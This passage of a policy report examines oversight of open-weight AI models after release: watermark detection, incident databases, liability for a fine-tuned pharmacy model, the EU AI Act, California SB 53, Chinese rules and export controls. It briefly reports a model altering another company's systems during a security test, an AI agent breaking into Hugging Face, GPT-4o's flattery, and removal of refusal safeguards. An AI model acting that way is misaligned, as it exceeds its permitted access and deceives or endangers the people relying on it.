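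z = (f − n/2) / (√n / 2)

A high z-score suggests a watermark. A 200-token email with 130 tokens from the favoured group has a z-score of 4.2, which about one in 70,000 unwatermarked emails of that length would reach by chance. A 40-token message with the same proportion of favoured tokens (26 of 40) scores only 1.9, which about one in 25 unwatermarked messages of that length would reach.

A platform that used the stricter score to check a million ordinary 200-token posts would still wrongly flag about 14. Actual error rates could be higher, because these figures are calculated as if each token were a coin toss, and real writing is less random than that. A watermark is therefore more useful for estimating how much of a site's content came from a model than for accusing one person based on one short message.

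### Watching public copies and hosting companies

A developer can also search a hosting platform for derivatives of its model, test the popular ones and ask the platform to remove any that are plainly dangerous. There are far too many derivatives to check by hand, so the search needs some automation. Fingerprints could help identify derivatives whose uploaders have not named the parent model. The search will miss models that are never uploaded, and a criminal who fine-tunes a model at home has no need to upload it.

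For the largest models, cloud companies are probably in the best position to keep usage logs. Few people can run a model as large as GLM-5.3 themselves, and a company that rents out access knows who is paying. Such companies also offer Apertus. In September 2026, Xu and colleagues compared the speed of the larger Apertus model at five of them and on the project's own servers. These providers' customers don't have to download the weights, so they don't pass through the download gate, but each provider can check identities and log requests like any other hosted service.

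Tse and colleagues regard hosting platforms and deployers as the main places where identities can still be checked and usage monitored once a model's weights are public. But an abuser banned by one provider can go to another. Providers could warn each other about methods of attack without sharing customers' names, which would help them recognise the next attempt but not tell them whether the same person was behind it. When someone runs a small model on their own laptop, no provider can monitor how they use it.

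Developers can also study abuse of comparable hosted models and look for the same patterns in open ones. Z.ai, for example, sells hosted access to GLM-5.3 and can see what its customers try. This helps identify which attacks exist, but it is poor evidence of how common they are. The hosted service will tend to miss the most careful abusers, because people who want to avoid logs have the strongest reason to run the model themselves.

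### Incident reports

Incident reports are especially valuable for open weights because they do not depend on the cooperation of the person running the model. A victim can report a fake image or a fraudulent email without access to the computer that made it.

Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, including the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each uses its own criteria, and people do not agree on what counts as an incident. Workshop participants told NIST they were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. They also noted that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The databases are therefore more likely to record an unusual failure at a well-known company than a common failure at an obscure one.

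Some harms go unreported. If a model gives slightly worse advice to thousands of people, perhaps none of them will notice, although the total harm could be greater than in a single dramatic case.

Reports also can't show how risky a model is without some idea of how much people use it. If one model has ten reports and another has two, the first may simply have more users, or more users who know where to complain. Download counts are a poor guide to use, because one downloaded copy may serve a million customers while another is never used.

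The reports are more useful for learning how a model fails, provided they include details that news stories usually leave out: the exact version (ideally the hash of its weights), whether anyone had modified it, which safeguards were on, and what the user asked. With these details, a developer can try to reproduce the failure and add it to the tests for its next model, though it cannot fix the copies already in circulation.

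### When records lead to action

Records have led to action most clearly where someone still controlled the system or the files. When users complained that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI could restore the earlier version because it ran the service. Meta's legal notice to the Heretic project led to the removal of altered Llama models from the project's public repositories, but it did not remove copies from other people's computers.

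After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security team used its own records to work out what the attacking agent had done. A list of people who had downloaded a model would have been of little help, because the agent was reportedly an unreleased OpenAI model. Ordinary security logs kept by potential targets may be more useful than asking for more information on download forms.

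Gates have also led to action, but the clearest examples are refusals. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access* (hallowheart), a user who gives the Harbin Institute of Technology as their affiliation asks Meta to reconsider a rejected request for its sam3 models, which they want for academic research in robotics. The post gives no reason for the rejection, which could have been a sensible precaution, a legal restriction or a mistake. A refusal like this shows that someone used the record, but not that the refusal prevented any harm.

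### Privacy, exclusion and cost

The complaint that Apertus's gate violates privacy seems overstated, since the gate asks for a username and an email address and the project publishes a privacy policy. The objection gets stronger as a gate asks for more information, because a list of everyone who wanted a model for weapons research or sexual health, with their employers and countries, would be a target for theft.

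Usage logs are far more intrusive than download records. People discuss illnesses, debts and marriages with chatbots, and Rao and colleagues cite therapy apps as a case where models handle private information. Removing names does not always protect users' privacy, because the times and details of someone's activity can identify them. A company can publish summaries instead, but a summary that reveals less about individuals is also less useful for investigating one of them.

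A developer can learn how a model fails mostly from totals and anonymous examples, but an investigator tracing an abuser needs an identity and a particular conversation. This is a reason to keep separate records for the two purposes. A service could keep identifiable logs for a short time, restrict who can open them, and then retain only summaries. Requiring everyone who runs open weights to send logs to the developer would be a mistake, because it would expose the records of hospitals and banks that chose open weights to keep those records in-house, while criminals could ignore the requirement.

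Poorly administered gates can shut out legitimate users. In *Gated Models*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, someone who helps host medical models for Stanford's Shah Lab describes having to reject people over errors in their forms. The lab asks for proof such as valid ethics training, which is reasonable for medical research. But the website had no box for explaining a rejection, and users could not see reasons sent through the programming interface. Hugging Face's documentation describes these reasons as visible, so the company may since have fixed this. The documentation also states that rejected users cannot request access again, so one wrong entry could permanently lock out a researcher unless a developer resets the request, which is now possible.

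Location checks can be just as crude. Developers can block EU users from a gated model, and Hugging Face infers their location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. This might block an American researcher visiting Paris and let in a French one visiting New York.

Monitoring also costs money and requires people who understand the results. Workshop participants described both as obstacles, and a clinic or small software firm will find them harder to overcome than a cloud company will. Relying on customer feedback has limits too, because most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

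It makes sense to ask more of a company that sells a powerful model to thousands of strangers than of a clinic that uses one to summarise its own letters. The clinic could reasonably keep no central log of conversations, but it should still record which version of the model it ran, with what settings and between which dates, and give staff a way to report mistakes. This takes very little effort and lets the clinic match a later complaint to the version that caused it.

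## Who answers for a model after release

A complaint about an open-weight model often reaches someone who cannot fix the fault. The developer knows most about the model but does not control the copies, while a company running a copy can switch it off but may know little about how it works. A fair way to divide responsibility is to ask what each could have prevented and can still stop.

### What each party still controls

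Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) maps those who bring a model to its users, including its developers, the people who adapt it and the services that host it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national committee on cybersecurity standards, divides safety duties among model developers, service providers and users.

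| Party | Control before any harm | What it can do afterwards | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, tests, the decision to publish | Warn users, publish a corrected version | Skipped tests, concealed faults, false claims |
| Modifier | Its own training data, tests of the changed model | Take down its version, warn its users | Whatever its changes added or weakened |
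| Hosting platform | Rules for uploads, labels and gates | Remove or label files | Ignoring a credible warning |
| Deployer | Choice of model, filters, human checks | Switch the model off, compensate victims | Using the model for a job without testing it for that job |

The duties of developers and of those who modify their models overlap. Developers publish weights partly so that people will fine-tune them, so they can hardly claim they didn't foresee it. A developer that knows ordinary fine-tuning weakens its model's refusals should tell users. But it would be unreasonable to blame the developer for every fault that a careless modifier introduces.

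Responsibility for deliberate misuse is harder to divide. A fraudster who retrains a model at home is both its modifier and its deployer, and will not voluntarily answer for either role. In such cases, the developer's decision whether to publish is the last point at which a responsible organisation can prevent severe harm.

### A customer harmed by a fine-tuned model

Suppose an online pharmacy downloads a model with 8 billion parameters under the MIT licence. It fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of its own customer-service chats and puts the result on its website. The original model usually told people to ask a pharmacist before combining medicines, but the new version answers directly. It tells a customer that two drugs are safe to take together, and she ends up in hospital.

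The pharmacy had the most chances to prevent this. It could have tested the model again after fine-tuning it, blocked questions about drug interactions or sent them to a pharmacist. The developer's share of the blame depends on what it knew and what it told users. If it warned in the model card that fine-tuning could weaken medical refusals, the pharmacy ignored good advice. If it had seen the same dangerous answers in its own tests and still recommended the model for health services, it should share the blame. The hosting platform just stored the file, so it should share the blame only if it had received reports of the fault and done nothing.

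In an American negligence case, the customer would generally have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her injury. This is easiest to show against the pharmacy, which dealt with her directly. The MIT licence disclaims the developer's liability, but she never accepted it. The disclaimer matters more if the pharmacy tries to recover its losses from the developer.

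To bring the developer into the case, the customer would need evidence that the fault existed before the fine-tuning. Open weights make this easier because her lawyers can download the original model and ask it the same question many times. The provider of a hosted model may already have replaced the version that caused the harm.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured customer therefore has to prove a defect, an injury and the link between them, but not carelessness. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer.

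The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A business that builds such software into its product still answers for the result, so the exclusion would not protect the pharmacy. It might protect a university that published the original weights. A company that publishes weights to win customers for its cloud service would find it harder to argue that its activity was not commercial. Courts have not yet decided such a case.

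### What a credible commitment contains

A lawsuit comes after the injury, and the customer may not be able to afford one. A developer can also commit in advance to overseeing a model after its release, but it is easy to word such a commitment so vaguely that nobody could show a breach.

| Part of the commitment | A vague version | A version that outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Senior leaders consider the risks | A named post can stop a release, and the company discloses any decision to overrule it |
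| Outside testers | The company consults experts | The company names the testers and their access, and they can publish their findings |
| Incident response | The company provides an email address | It sets a deadline for replies and rules for warning users, and keeps a public list of faults |
| Scheduled review | The company updates its policy when necessary | It fixes a date, and reviews sooner if someone finds a stronger way to modify the model |
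| Consequence for breach | The company regrets any failure | The next release waits until an outside reviewer has reported on the breach |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on most of these subjects. It covers detecting, investigating and externally reporting serious incidents, getting input from external experts, allocating responsibility, and assessing the framework itself.

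Incident response must work differently for open weights, because the developer can only publish a correction and try to reach the people who need it. The developer should therefore publish a list of faults on its website, identify the affected files by their hashes, and send the list to the main platforms and cloud companies.

Reviews also matter more, because the weights stay the same while the tools for modifying them improve. A review a year after release might show that outsiders can now get much more dangerous help from the model than the original tests suggested. The developer could then warn the people most likely to face an attack and change its plans for the next release.

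The penalty for breaking a published policy is the hardest part of the policy to write, because a company that sets its own penalty can usually waive it. One remedy is to give someone else the power to act. A contract could let an outside tester publish its findings without the company's permission, or a law could penalise a company for breaking its own policy.

### Promises and conduct

Laws have started to refer to developers' safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 developers on 65 criteria each. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence from before 3 June 2026.

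| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | No |

Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, all best known for open weights, scored badly on the index. This is some evidence that the companies whose models are hardest to recall have published the least about how they manage risk. It does not show that they do the least to manage it, because the index relies heavily on public documents and three of the four did not answer its survey. One of its 37 indicators also covers whether a company stops fine-tuning from disabling safeguards, which is far harder when anyone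 can download the weights.

Some of the grades may be out of date. The reviewers criticised Z.ai and DeepSeek for having no published safety framework. Z.ai has since co-written one, and DeepSeek briefly published its three-tier policy in December 2026. A new framework should improve a company's grade for promises, but reviewers will need longer to assess the company's conduct.

The problem with the highest-ranked companies is that they have gone back on promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors did. That is defensible, since a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals continue. But the public can no longer rely on the original promise, and each company can cite another as its reason for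 continuing.

The index also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth". For example, OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. These failures fall in the first and last rows of the commitment table above, and better testing would not fix them.

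DeepSeek's release of V3.2 without evident safety testing shows how little outsiders can conclude when a company has promised nothing. Transformer accepted that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept the results private, and thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. The criticism is therefore that nobody outside the company could tell whether it had checked that the model was safe.

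The silence may also have affected other companies. Transformer argued that DeepSeek's apparent negligence made it easier for American developers to justify cutting corners, because they could say that dangerous models would exist anyway. DeepSeek could have weakened that justification with very little effort by stating which tests it had run, even if it withheld the details.

### The EU's AI Act

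The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A provider is normally the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Offering a model for download counts as putting it on the market, even if the company is based outside the EU.

#### The open-source exemption

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most providers must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source providers can be exempt from all of these duties except the copyright policy and the data summary.

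To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let people use, change and share the model, and the provider must not charge for it. The Apache 2.0 licence should pass. The Llama 4 and Kimi K3 licences would have difficulty passing, because Llama 4's requires the largest companies to get Meta's permission and Kimi K3's requires many cloud companies to sign a separate agreement.

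The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computation if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must test the model against attacks, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Protection from theft makes little difference once the weights are public, but the other duties still matter.

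The threshold misses some strong open models. A common estimate of training effort is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, the model from which V3.2 descends, gives 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. V3.2 had further training, but DeepSeek would have had to triple the original effort before the presumption applied. The Commission would otherwise have to designate the model, which takes an official decision and so would probably come after people had downloaded it.

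#### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training effort. In the pharmacy example, suppose the developer trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations
- One-third of that: 2.4 × 10^23 operations
- The pharmacy's fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 4.8 × 10^18 operations

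The pharmacy would have to do 50,000 times as much training to become a provider of the model. If it did not know how much computation was used to train the original model, its threshold would instead be a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

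The rule spares small businesses from having to document a model they did not build. But its threshold is based on how much training someone did, not how dangerous the result is. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, so a person who does that and uploads the result would stay well below the threshold. According to the European Commission, even someone above it only has to document the changes and the new training data.

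A company can become a model's provider without modifying the model. Freshfields, a law firm, describes a developer that supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. The developer normally remains the model's provider, but if it has clearly excluded such use, the other company becomes the provider. A licence term can therefore transfer legal duties to another company even if the model still reaches the EU.

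The one-third rule and its fallback figures come from the Commission's guidelines, which show how it intends to enforce the Act but do not bind the courts. The 10^25 threshold for systemic risk is in the Act itself.

#### The Commission's powers

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also lets the Commission demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

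A recall order would work well against a hosted service, but a developer of open weights could comply by deleting its download page, and existing copies would remain. The Commission's more useful powers over open weights are therefore those it can use early, such as demanding a risk assessment when a developer gives notice that a model will cross the threshold. A fine could also deter a company with customers in Europe, but it would be a much weaker deterrent for a small foreign developer with no European office or revenue.

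### California and the federal government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on it that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks.

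The law has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, which covers releasing weights for download. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 also adds the missing penalty for broken promises. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. That is little for a company with billions in revenue, and a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. Still, the penalty gives someone outside the company a reason to check whether it followed its framework. The law's main limitation for open weights is its training compute threshold. DeepSeek V3, for example, used about a thirtieth of the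 compute needed to reach it.

The US federal government's voluntary safety review apparently covers closed models but not open-weight ones, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). However, the government has disclosed little about the programme.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

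How far these bills apply to open weights will depend on how the final texts define a covered model, a developer and a release. Requiring approval before release could keep dangerous weights from the public, but the government would achieve much less by blocking a model after publication. The liability proposal would need a rule for models that somebody else has modified, or courts would have to decide cases like the pharmacy's with little guidance.

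### China's framework and draft export rules

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260, a standards committee, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework is guidance rather than law. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, the previous version had already responded to the spread of open-source models.

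TC260 recognises faults in both closed and open models. The company behind a closed model sets the safety rules alone, and outsiders find them hard to audit or adjust. With an open model, people can remove or weaken the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. This assessment is even-handed, and it comes from China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open models.

China has also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreign access through a website, app or API. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

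The exemption is sensible, since a licence for files already on thousands of foreign computers would be pointless. The important question is whether a developer needs a licence before a new model's first release, because even a simplified one would give Chinese officials a regular opportunity to stop the release.

Beijing can probably already stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that it could do so by legal or other means, and that it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for both open source and secure, controllable AI. Webster reads this as a sign that the balance between the two is unsettled, not as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk.

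Webster doubts that dissidents' use of open models would lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches the platforms they would need to reach people. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a more likely cause. If so, a serious attack using a Chinese open model could change the policy quickly, with little warning for foreign businesses that rely on new Chinese releases.

### Compulsory review, export controls and bans

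The American argument over restrictions grew much more intense in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing American research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In response, Nvidia organised an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which appears on Microsoft's website and compares open weights with the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign.

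Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position on 27 July. Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights and regards those without dangerous abilities as a public good. Amodei argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop terrorists or hackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic instead supports three measures:

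- controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on huge numbers of another model's answers;
- compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones.

Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights help competition and give customers more control, but disagreed with its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology the opposite could be true, because a capable model might help someone make a virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to produce and distribute. Amodei wanted tests to settle such questions. Tests can measure what a model can do, but they are less useful for measuring how fast a society could respond, so officials would still have to use judgement.

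In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) was unconvinced by the company's claim. The article's full title accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good, and Masnick points out that the company has never released an open-weight model. Anthropic competes with open models, so its motives deserve some suspicion. So do those of several of the letter's signatories. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on.

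#### The same review for open and closed models

MacCarthy goes further than Anthropic by proposing to ban models that fail a compulsory review. The argument for including open-weight models is that publishing the weights is a business decision and does not make a model any safer. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test, after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that version should face less scrutiny.

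Critics usually object that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. A researcher at the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and received instructions, though MacCarthy does not say whether they would have worked. MacCarthy replies to the objection that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them.

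That reply is rather weak, because the provider of a closed model can refuse to offer fine-tuning and can ban customers who appear to be distilling it. A better answer is to test the open model without its safeguards. Reviewers could then apply the same risk limit to both kinds of release but use different tests.

#### Export controls

An export control can work only at a point where somebody can still refuse access. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, calls these points chokepoints. Chips are one, because a developer needs many of them and few companies make the best, but nobody can refuse access to model weights once they are published.

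Even a hosted model proved difficult to control. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as available without borders, according to Lawfare.

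The government lifted the order after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody (2026) concludes in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere. Still, the order got Anthropic to add safeguards, a result that a government could not have got from the developer of a model that people had already downloaded.

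Chip controls avoid this difficulty, but while slowing the development of dangerous models, they could also encourage the open release of those that are built. Webster notes that Chinese companies struggle to serve their users and train new models with the chips they have. Publishing a model's weights lets customers run it on their own hardware, so a chip shortage gives companies another reason to publish.

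#### Where banned models would go

Many critics of bans argue that bans affect only the people who obey them. The Next Web points out that Anthropic used this argument against the June order, and the letter's supporters used it a month later to defend open weights. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, expects that American companies would lose access to banned models while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". The remaining users would be harder to see because they would move from well-known platforms to private servers and file-sharing networks.

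MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws. Governments could enforce a ban against Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, and most ordinary users would not bother to look elsewhere. MacCarthy accepts that foreign platforms are a problem and wants the US and China to cooperate on a few narrow dangers, such as biological weapons.

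Both sides are probably right about different models. Someone who wants to run GLM-5.3 at full quality will usually need a cloud company's hardware, so a ban could make running it much harder. A ban would probably do less to stop people from running a model that fits on a laptop. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributor eventually took it down, but copies still circulate widely.

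Losing visibility is a real drawback of a ban, but how much is lost depends on what anyone could see before. The developer already sees nothing when people run a model on their own machines. But a ban could drive some users of cloud services away from a company that checks identities and keeps logs. A narrower rule could forbid public downloads while letting approved cloud services keep offering a dangerous model to vetted customers. That would preserve some oversight and legitimate use, although it would favour the largest cloud companies.

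An American ban or licensing system would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. Vagle recommends building in First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court described some of these in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, when it required censors to decide quickly and give prompt access to a court. Those rules would suit model releases, since a regulator could otherwise block a release by never replying, without showing that the model was dangerous.
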